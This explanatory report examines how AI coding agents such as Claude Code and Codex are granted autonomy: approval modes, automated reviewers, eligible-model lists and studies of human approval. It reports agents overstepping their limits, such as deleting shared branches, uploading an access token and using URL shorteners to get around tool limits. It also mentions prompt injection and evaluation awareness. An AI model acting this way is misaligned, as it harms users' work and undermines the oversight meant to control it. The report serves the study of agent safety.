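# Deciding How Much Autonomy a Deployed AI Agent Gets, Model by Model

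## Agents, approvals and model versions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or operating websites, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used agents that write software. A wrong command can delete a week's work or publish a password, so both can stop and ask a person before taking a risky step. They can also run with few such questions or none.

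The developer decides how few approvals an agent needs, and the number may differ between models. In Claude Code, for instance, several older models cannot use a mode that requires little human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. They argue that developers can set this deliberately, whatever the agent can do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended if the job is simple enough.

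### From a request to an action

Suppose a programmer types "clean up old branches" into Claude Code. A branch is a separate line of work in git, a system for tracking versions of code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while others are on a shared server, where colleagues may still need them. The programmer has not said which branches to remove or how old a branch must be to count as old.

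*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, gives an adapted version of a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a delete command.

The model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call: a request that the surrounding software carry out one action. That software is the harness, which supplies the tools, runs them and enforces permissions. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out the general cycle. For the branches it would go roughly like this:

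1. The harness sends the model the programmer's request, along with standing instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, say a command that lists the branches on the server.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. Listing changes nothing, so the command runs without a question and the harness feeds the list back to the model.
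4. The model picks out the names that look old and returns another tool call, this time to delete eleven branches from the server.
5. The harness checks again. In Claude Code's Manual mode the programmer now sees the command and answers yes or no.
6. After a yes, the harness runs the command and passes the result to the model, which asks for another tool call or closes with a plain reply. After a no, the model receives a rejection message in place of a result. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

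The prompt at step 5 is the programmer's main chance to stop the deletion. A rule written beforehand can also forbid the command in every mode, and pressing Escape cancels a command while it runs. Once the branches are deleted, Claude Code's own undo function cannot restore them. It relies on snapshots taken before Claude Code edits files, and according to Anthropic's guide to the product, these checkpoints do not cover remote systems, where the branches were stored.

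A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, networks and systems that a command can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which limits what commands can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. By default, Codex commands run without network access and cannot write to the folder where git keeps its records. Deleting a branch on the server needs the network, and deleting a local one means writing to that folder, so both attempts would fail inside the sandbox and Codex would have to ask before going further. The sandbox blocks the deletion of a worthless local branch just as it blocks the deletion of a colleague's work.

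An automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks proposed actions, can also take the person's place at the prompt. Claude Code uses one in its auto mode. Codex has one called Auto-review, which replaces the user's approval at the sandbox boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Anthropic gives the branch deletion as an example of what its reviewer should block, because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

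### Capability, propensity, permission, authorization

Capability is what a model can do. Current coding models can easily write a command that deletes eleven branches. Propensity is what a model tends to do, such as how often it acts on the server without asking first when a request is vague. Permission is what the harness will run without pausing for approval. Authorization is what the user agreed to.

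An agent's action often has permission or authorization but not both. A programmer may pre-approve every shell command to avoid prompts. If the agent then deletes branches containing colleagues' work, it has permission but not authorization, because nobody asked for that. (Claude Code suspends such blanket rules in auto mode, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would bypass the reviewer.) A deletion can also be authorized but not permitted, as when a user asks the agent to delete a specific branch but a company-wide rule forbids the command.

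Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The workaround exploited a gap in what the harness enforced, so the model had permission in a narrow technical sense, but it was hardly authorized to get around the limits. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

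Of the four, authorization is the hardest to pin down because it depends on how one interprets the user's words. Anthropic has its reviewer read them strictly, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch delete, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the history on a server. Telling Claude "you can force-push" is not enough; the user must also name the branch. Few people are that explicit with a colleague, and a reasonable person could hold that "clean up old branches" does authorize deleting some branches. The strict reading causes more interruptions, but it keeps the agent from settling an ambiguity in favour of the destructive option.

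### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's March post lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. Any of them could lead an agent to delete the same branches, but they require different tests.

| Cause | How it could lead to the deletion | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The model has understood the goal, and goes further than the user would approve because a clean server looks like a more thorough job | Tasks with a tempting step beyond the user's instructions; testers count how often the model takes it |
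| Honest mistake | The model treats shared branches as its own | Tasks in which the reach of an action is easy to misjudge; testers look at whether the model checks before acting |
| Prompt injection | A file in the project contains planted instructions to delete the branches | Attacks hidden in files, web pages and tool results; testers count how many succeed |
| Misalignment | The model pursues a goal of its own, and the branches are in the way | Sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model would or could covertly undermine its task, its users or its overseers |

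Anthropic says the defence is to block the action in all four cases, so an automated reviewer can largely ignore the cause. But the cause matters a good deal when deciding which models to trust with less approval, because a new version can improve on one cause and get worse on another.

Overeagerness and honest mistakes are easy to confuse because both leave the same command in the log. A tester can separate them by varying the information the model is given. If the model deletes branches after reading that they belong to other people, it didn't do so out of ignorance. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to these two causes because it had examples of them from internal testing. Its log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted changes to a live production database.

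Direct evidence is thinnest on misalignment. In March Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests every model for this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment.

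### Miss rate and false-block rate

A person or second model reviewing an agent's actions can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the reviewer allows, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer blocks. Anthropic uses the statistical names, false-negative rate and false-positive rate.

In an invented case, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which should be blocked. The reviewer blocks 15 of the 20 and allows 5, so the miss rate is 5/20, or 25%. It also blocks 49 of the 980 acceptable actions, so the false-block rate is 49/980, or 5%.

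The two percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The miss rate of 25% is a share of the 20 actions in 1,000 that should have been blocked, so 5 got through. The false-block rate of 5% is a share of the other 980 actions, so 49 of the reviewer's 64 blocks were wrong. A reviewer that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero, but nobody would use the agent.

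Suppose another model replaces the old one in the same product and proposes 60 bad actions per 1,000 instead of 20. If the reviewer still misses a quarter of them, 15 get through instead of 5, so the harm triples even though the reviewer's miss rate is unchanged.

### Same harness, new model

A new model version changes what reaches the permission rules, the sandbox and the prompts, even if those stay the same. The model determines which commands come up for a decision, how many it issues in a row, whether it asks the user a question first, and what it does after a command is refused.

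Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how much can change with a new model. In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) reports that it works for longer on its own and advises users to hand over the whole task at the start and say when they want the model to stop for their input. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* mentions audits and code migrations that last several hours and run end to end with little oversight. Longer runs make it more likely that the model will overstep at some point, even if it is no more likely to do so at any single step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one action in 1,000 oversteps, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such action is then about 5% in a session of 50 actions and about 39% in a session of 500.

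Propensity also changes between models, and developers report that it has recently improved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or to act outside the boundaries it has been given. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra makes a similar comparison with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic browsing and professional computer settings. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. This comparison is useful because it covers two models doing the same kind of work, but it doesn't include either model's rate of flags, which anyone deciding on approvals needs as well as the trend.

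A new model can be safer in some respects and less safe in others. Opus 5.5 did as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but in the card's agentic tests it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A general verdict that the new model is "safer" would not be enough for a product team to decide which approval prompts it can remove. Past experience is also only a partial guide, because capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale, a possibility the August risk report notes.

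### What a system card contains

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety and capability tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research organisation, describes such cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. The Opus 5.5 card is typical in its range. It covers:

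- help with chemical and biological weapons
- the model's ability to speed up AI research
- hacking skills
- responses to harmful requests, and the wellbeing of users
- behaviour as an agent, including resistance to prompt injection
- alignment

Much of this has little to do with approval prompts. The agentic and alignment tests are relevant but need careful reading. Anthropic ran the agentic safety tests in Claude Code and computer-use settings without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results describe the model with fewer protections than customers get. Knowing which model is deployed is also not enough to know its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms with different levels of protection.

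Developers write these cards about their own products. Outsiders sometimes contribute, but their work may not cover the behaviour a reader is concerned about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release and drafted a summary for the card. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. The work concerned the model's effect on AI research, and METR states that its summary does not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so it provides no independent evidence on whether Opus 5.5 would delete the wrong branches.

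A developer putting a new model version into an existing agent has to decide, for each kind of action, whether the model may take it without a person's approval. The developer might let the model list branches and delete local branches that it created itself, but require approval for anything on the server. Each of these decisions needs its own evidence from tests of that model version in something close to the agent's actual harness.

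## Setting the levels and listing which models may use them

A developer who wants to match models to levels of autonomy must first write the levels down. A usable level states which actions the agent may take alone, which it must refer to someone else, and to whom. Two research groups have each published a five-level scheme, but the modes in real products don't match either one neatly.

### Five roles for the user

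Feng and colleagues build their levels around what the user does while the agent works. They hold the model, the tools and the request constant and vary only the user's role. Their own example is a research question about the economic impact of generative AI, but the branch clean-up works just as well:

1. Operator: the programmer plans the job and calls on the agent for pieces of it. They decide which branches are old and ask the agent for the command. The agent may suggest steps but takes none without approval.
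2. Collaborator: both plan and both work. The agent drafts a list, and the programmer edits it, keeps the server branches and hands over the local ones. They can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the programmer for knowledge and preferences, such as which branches colleagues still use. The programmer can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
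4. Approver: the agent does the whole job and comes back only when the consequences are serious, say before it deletes anything from the server.
5. Observer: the agent does the job and the programmer watches, with little left to do except stop it in an emergency.

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise, where a wrong action has serious consequences or someone will be held accountable for it. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools, so an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

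### Levels set by accountability

The roles describe how a person and an agent might share a job, but they don't help anyone decide which arrangement to allow. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Separating Capability from Permission* and offer a decision procedure. They work at ExxonMobil and wrote their scheme for a large company, where engineers, lawyers and risk staff all have to apply it.

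Allowed Autonomy Levels describe what an organization authorizes a deployed agent to do. An agent should never run at a higher level than the organization is prepared to take responsibility for.

- A1, "hands on": a person carries out the task and calls the agent for single, bounded pieces. A mistake goes no further than that one call.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice and people take all the actions. Bad advice can still lead to a bad decision.
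- A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out tasks of several steps under supervision. Each action needs a person's approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other means of limiting the damage.
- A4, "mind on": a person sets the goal, the success criteria and the constraints beforehand, then leaves the individual steps alone, even ones that nobody can reverse.
- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them on behalf of the organization.

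Reviewers first rate the agent's capability on Zheng and colleagues' scale from C1 to C5, which determines the highest autonomy level it can be given. An agent that can reason, plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define is a C3 and can go no higher than A3. One that can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal is a C4 and can go no higher than A4. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the actions are reversible and who is accountable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organization should redesign the application before deploying it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to end up between A1 and A3.

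The two schemes disagree on whether an agent's capability sets a ceiling on its autonomy. For Feng and colleagues, a weak agent can work alone if its task is simple and well defined. Zheng and colleagues would keep a simple pattern-recognition model at A1, but they also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling. If capability does limit autonomy, a developer has a reason to leave a weak model off the list for a level even if it is unlikely to overstep, because it may not plan well enough to work alone.

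A single level for a whole agent is also rather coarse. Zheng and colleagues count the actions of a coding agent that commits changes to a repository as reversible, unlike those of an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. But the same coding agent can delete branches from a server, and Claude Code's undo function cannot restore them. So a coding agent may satisfy the conditions for A3 when it commits changes but not when it deletes a branch.

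### How the modes in Claude Code and Codex compare

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent must ask before doing anything except reading. The acceptEdits mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands, including deletion, in its working folder without asking. In Plan mode, the agent can explore and propose changes, but it normally can't make edits until the user approves the plan. In Auto mode, an automated reviewer checks actions in place of the user. In dontAsk mode, the harness allows only what the user or the built-in rules have already approved and refuses everything else without asking. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all prompts and checks, and Anthropic reserves it for isolated containers and virtual machines.

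In Codex, a person decides by default whether to allow exceptions to the sandbox, and Auto-review gives that decision to a second model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. Full Access is the Codex counterpart to bypassPermissions.

Neither group of researchers placed these modes on its scale, so the placements in the fourth column below are judgements, and some are arguable.

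| Mode | Runs without a person's approval | Who decides the rest | Closest levels | How a session gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reads | User | Between operator and consultant; A3 | Open to any model, and the fallback when auto mode is unavailable |
| Claude Code: acceptEdits | Reads, plus edits and common file commands in the working folder | User | Approver; A3, with exceptions | User setting |
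| Claude Code: auto | Reads, edits in the working folder, and whatever the reviewer allows | Automated reviewer, then the user after repeated blocks | Approver, seldom called on; A4 | Product default or user setting, but only on eligible models |
| Claude Code: bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Nobody, apart from a few fixed exceptions | Observer; A4 | User setting |
| Codex: default | Actions that fit inside the sandbox | User | Approver; A3 | Product default |
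| Codex: Auto-review | Actions that fit inside the sandbox, and exceptions the reviewer allows | Automated reviewer | Approver, seldom called on; A4 | User or administrator setting |
| Codex: Full Access | Everything | Nobody | Observer; A4 | User setting |

Manual mode is hard to place because each user role covers both who plans the work and who approves it. The agent plans the whole branch clean-up, as it would with the user as consultant, but the user approves every consequential step, which is closer to the operator level.

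The acceptEdits mode mostly meets the conditions for A3, because someone who reviews the edits afterwards can usually undo them. But it also lets the agent delete files in the working folder. In the Claude Code changelog, Anthropic (2026) noted in October that the product's undo command does not restore edits the agent makes through the shell. If the agent deletes a file that git isn't tracking, the user may have no copy left. On a strict reading of A3, that deletion needs approval.

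Auto mode raises a more basic problem, because neither scheme has an obvious place for an automated reviewer. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an AI system, but they define the user as whoever makes the original request, which the reviewer never does. Replacing the programmer with a reviewer therefore raises the agent's autonomy by their definition, even if the reviewer stops more bad actions than the programmer would have. Under the accountability scheme, the level depends on whether a reviewer counts as a means of limiting damage. If it does, one could argue for A3. But "eyes on" describes a person who is supervising, and in auto mode the user may be away, so A4 seems more accurate.

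Auto mode changes the agent's behaviour as well as how its requests are handled. Anthropic writes that it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user loses some of the consultant's role along with most of the approver's. In the case of the vague instruction "clean up old branches", a clarifying question would have prevented the harm.

If the reviewer keeps refusing actions, a person gets involved again. Claude Code brings back permission prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A non-interactive run usually has nobody to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues working. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten among the last fifty reviews.

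The two reviewers also check different actions. In Codex, the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is separate and optional. In auto mode, reads and edits in the working folder generally skip the reviewer, existing rules settle some other actions, and nearly everything else goes to review. "Automated reviewer" in the table therefore covers a narrower range of actions in Codex than in Claude Code, and a model that is safe enough for one arrangement may not be for the other.

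The dontAsk mode is missing from the table because it doesn't belong on a ladder. Like the calculator agent, an agent in this mode runs with no user involvement, which makes it highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, but it can do very little. A developer could reasonably let a less trusted model run in dontAsk mode for months and still keep it out of auto mode.

### Which models may use auto mode

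For each mode, the developer can also list the model versions that may run in it (an eligible-model list). The clearest public example is the list for Claude Code's auto mode.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch post from March 2026, named two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's model families include Haiku, which is small and fast, Sonnet for everyday coding, Opus for harder reasoning, and Fable for the longest and hardest tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported at the time that the mode excluded older versions and third-party platforms.

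By September the list was longer and depended on where the customer got the model. On its own API and on a version of its platform that runs on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic accepted Opus 4.6 or later, Sonnet 4.6 or later, and the Fable models. On the outside cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, it accepted only Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or later, and the Fable models. It excluded Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, the Claude 3 models and all Haiku models everywhere.

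Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October. By late November, it had updated its documentation to exclude only Haiku 4.5 instead of the whole Haiku family. It had also added Haiku 5.5 to the list for outside clouds and changed "Sonnet 5" there to "Sonnet 5 or later". On those clouds, a session with any model not on that list starts in Manual mode. Haiku 5.5 is very probably eligible on Anthropic's own API too, since the family-wide exclusion is gone and the API's list has otherwise been looser.

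Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* describes a hands-on test in which auto mode appeared with some models and not others. A user can run into this restriction without having chosen an old model, because Claude Code accepts short names that refer to different versions on different providers. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, "sonnet" meant Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's API this autumn but Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock, and "opus" meant Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. Two programmers who both ask for Sonnet can therefore get different models, only one of which may run in auto mode. To get the newer model on Bedrock, a programmer has to select it by its full name or change a setting.

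Much of the list consists of minimum versions, such as "Opus 4.6 or later", which covered Opus 5.5 before that model existed. When Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to Claude Code in November, the changelog entry gave its price and the amount of text it can handle but didn't mention auto mode, which the list already allowed for Fable models. The public wording makes new models in these families eligible by default, though Anthropic may well test each one before allowing it to use auto mode, and it can switch auto mode off from its own servers. Haiku 5.5 is the exception, a single version that Anthropic added by name.

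The list also does not rank models by how far Anthropic trusts them to act without approval. In its table of common setups, Anthropic requires a supported model for auto mode. For fully unattended work in bypassPermissions, it requires a container, a virtual machine or similar isolation, but no particular model. A programmer who uses Opus 4.5 in Claude Code therefore cannot have a reviewer check the agent's commands, but apparently can run the same agent with no reviewer at all. This is less alarming if people isolate the agent, but it is unclear how many do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions.

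Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI lists no eligible models in its May 2026 documentation for Auto-review, which a user or administrator turns on with a line in a configuration file. Enterprises can replace part of the reviewer's policy and individual users can supply their own, so customers adjust the rules rather than the choice of model. Codex has since adopted stricter defaults for models with strong hacking skills. This is also gating by model version, but it tightens approval for more capable models, whereas Anthropic's list excludes older ones.

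### Why these models and not others

Anthropic lists the eligible models among the requirements for auto mode but does not explain the choice there, in the launch post, or in the August post about the new default. Several explanations are possible, and the public evidence fits some better than others.

The published results don't show whether the excluded models did worse in safety tests. The August post breaks down auto mode results by model for only one evaluation, in which the outside firm Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agents with prompt injections. The Claude models in it were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all of them eligible. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Opus 4.7, but the reported results leave that model out. Anthropic published no comparable figures for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the two models it admitted first, or for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which it kept out.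 The evaluation also used software from July, so it cannot have been the basis for a list from March.

The difference between providers is harder still to explain by the models' own behaviour. Opus 4.6 should behave much the same on Bedrock as on Anthropic's API, yet Anthropic allows it in auto mode on only one of them. There could still be a safety reason if the protections around the model differ. Anthropic notes that some platforms and regions don't yet have its server-side checks of proposed actions, so Claude Code runs the reviewer itself there. A developer might reasonably require a newer, more robust model where fewer protections would catch its mistakes. That is a plausible guess about Anthropic's reasoning.

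Technical support explains more of the pattern. Auto mode needs two working models, the agent and its reviewer, and the customer's provider has to offer both. Claude Code's default reviewer is Sonnet 5. If the provider doesn't offer Sonnet 5 or the customer's organization has ruled it out, Claude Code generally falls back on the model already running the session. An eligible model may then have to review its own proposed actions, so Anthropic has both a technical and a safety reason to admit only models that can review competently. This would explain quite well why a small, older model such as Haiku 4.5 is excluded. It doesn't obviously explain why Opus 4.5 is excluded, unless that model is a much worse reviewer than Opus 4.6.

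The arrival of Haiku 5.5 also fits a technical explanation. Auto mode with Haiku 5.5 on the outside clouds requires Claude Code version 2.1.293, the same version Anthropic recommends for using Haiku 5.5 at all. Judging by the version numbers, the model became eligible as soon as the harness supported it, with no trial period, though Anthropic could have finished its tests before the release.

Cost is the weakest explanation for the list. Each review uses extra tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for models. Anthropic included Haiku 5.5, which costs just $0.10 per million input tokens at its base rate, even though the reviewer makes up a larger share of the bill when the agent is cheap. It also excluded Opus 4.5, from a family meant for harder work, where the reviewer's overhead should matter less. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and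 Team plans for that overhead but announced no change to the list.

Anthropic may have a commercial motive for limiting the feature to recent models, but this is nearly impossible to test from outside. A popular feature that works only on recent models gives customers a reason to move to them, and Anthropic doesn't have to maintain it for models it will eventually retire. Anthropic's August post promotes auto mode as making models built for long-running work, such as Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours. Eligibility may also once have varied by subscription. When auto mode reached the Pro plan in May, Anthropic wrote that it now "supports Sonnet 4.6 alongside Opus", although the launch post had already named Sonnet 4.6 for the Team plan. If Sonnet was eligible for only some paying customers in the meantime, the model's safety would be an odd explanation for the difference. But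 the May wording may simply have been imprecise.

The most useful evidence would be a comparison between a model that may use auto mode and one that may not. Anthropic could run Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in auto mode on the same tasks, with the same reviewer, and publish how often each overstepped and how often each followed a prompt injection. Much worse results for Opus 4.5 would suggest that it was excluded for safety, while similar results would mean Anthropic had some other reason.

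## Measuring what human approval catches

Whether a model belongs in auto mode depends partly on what auto mode replaces. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated reviewer missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions, and said that whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode makes the product more dangerous if people at the prompt would have stopped nearly all of those actions, but much safer if they would have stopped one in seven. In the second case, keeping a model out of auto mode leaves its users with the weaker check. The decision therefore requires knowing what share of overeager actions people approve in ordinary use.

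### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It reads these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive person would approve nearly all of those too. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 actions out of 10,000 that went beyond the sandbox and would have interrupted a user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%. Codex and Claude Code prompt for different things, so the comparison is loose, but if that reviewer was about right, a careful person could easily approve a larger share of prompts than Claude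 Code's users do.

Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People clearly do push back when a decision gets their attention. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, and users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure what share of dangers they catch.

Many users also turn off some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. 62% of users had either used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". A realistic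 baseline has to include commands that run without a prompt, because users have no chance to refuse them.

### One dangerous prompt in each of 1,053 sessions

Approval rates are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the prompts should have been refused. To address this, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to the dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

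The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so asking these testers as well would have added very little.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline compares different people. If fast clickers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the dangerous prompt's position at random.

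The setting could have biased the result either way. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and people may look harder at a command aimed at their own database, but knowing about the evaluation should have made them more careful. The commands were plainly dangerous, which suggests that most testers who approved one hadn't really read it.

The planted command's obvious danger probably improved auto mode's results too. Only the prompt's text changed, so the command presumably had little to do with the tester's task, and a reviewer that compares actions with the user's request should spot such a command easily. Deleting colleagues' branches after a request to "clean up old branches" is harder to catch because it resembles what the user asked for.

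Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands or how often auto mode would have, so the comparison is incomplete. These false-block rates are unlikely to overturn a gap of 75 percentage points, because auto mode blocked few harmless actions in Anthropic's other tests. But Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published the results to justify a new default, without naming the vendor or listing the commands. An outside replication would be very valuable.

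### A higher catch rate in another setting

The nearest thing to an outside check is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the testers' rate.

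Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Bad actions were common, at 7 of the 18, and people finished in about 11 minutes on average. The miss rate also depended on the action. In the group that approved everything individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. With this much variation, the literature does not provide a single human miss rate to use.

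Yan's results also cast some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts will restore people's attention. In a second group, a model handled 8 of the harmless actions and sent the other 10 actions, including all the overreach, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The groups are too small to distinguish that from the first group's 59.6%, but there is no sign of improvement. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that came back to them. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

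### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on severity and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a reversible change to local files scored 0, production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level.

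Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Anthropic hasn't published how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode, and those rates could change the conclusion. In an invented example with 100,000 sessions in each mode, if the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions, Anthropic's percentages give 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions with serious harm, so auto mode is slightly worse overall. If the pipeline flags 1,000 sessions in each mode, the counts are 63 and 24, and auto mode is much better.

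The pipeline may flag sessions unequally. If it reacts to dangerous attempts, it will flag auto mode sessions in which the reviewer blocked the attempt and no harm followed. Those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without changing the harm done.

The sessions may differ in other ways too. The manual ones may include older models that cannot use auto mode, which could account for part of the gap. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and the people who chose it may have been doing different work. It is unclear whether clicking "yes" counted as asking for an action. If it didn't, the 6.3% includes some harm that users knowingly accepted. Session length probably narrows the gap, since longer auto mode sessions would give the agent more chances to do damage.

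On balance, the comparison is reassuring about auto mode, but it is much weaker evidence than the planted commands provide. A random sample of all sessions in each mode, matched by model and type of task, would be more convincing.

### Careful reviewers

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a developer who, unlike the average user, reads every command. In August, it reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The March and August statements are compatible if the August results describe typical users. But Anthropic has published no catch rate for careful reviewers, so it is unknown how much worse auto mode is for them.

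It's also unclear how many such reviewers there are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often. The data are self-reported and the sample wasn't meant to be representative, though people seem more likely to understate this kind of carelessness than to exaggerate it.

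The same person may also review an agent's actions more carefully at some times than at others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny depends on trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the action's consequences. So a developer facing a deadline may read every command that touches a live database and approve the rest unread. Asking users how careful they are won't reliably show how much they check, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a formative study of 12 people, who could describe reduced oversight but might not recognize it as it happened.

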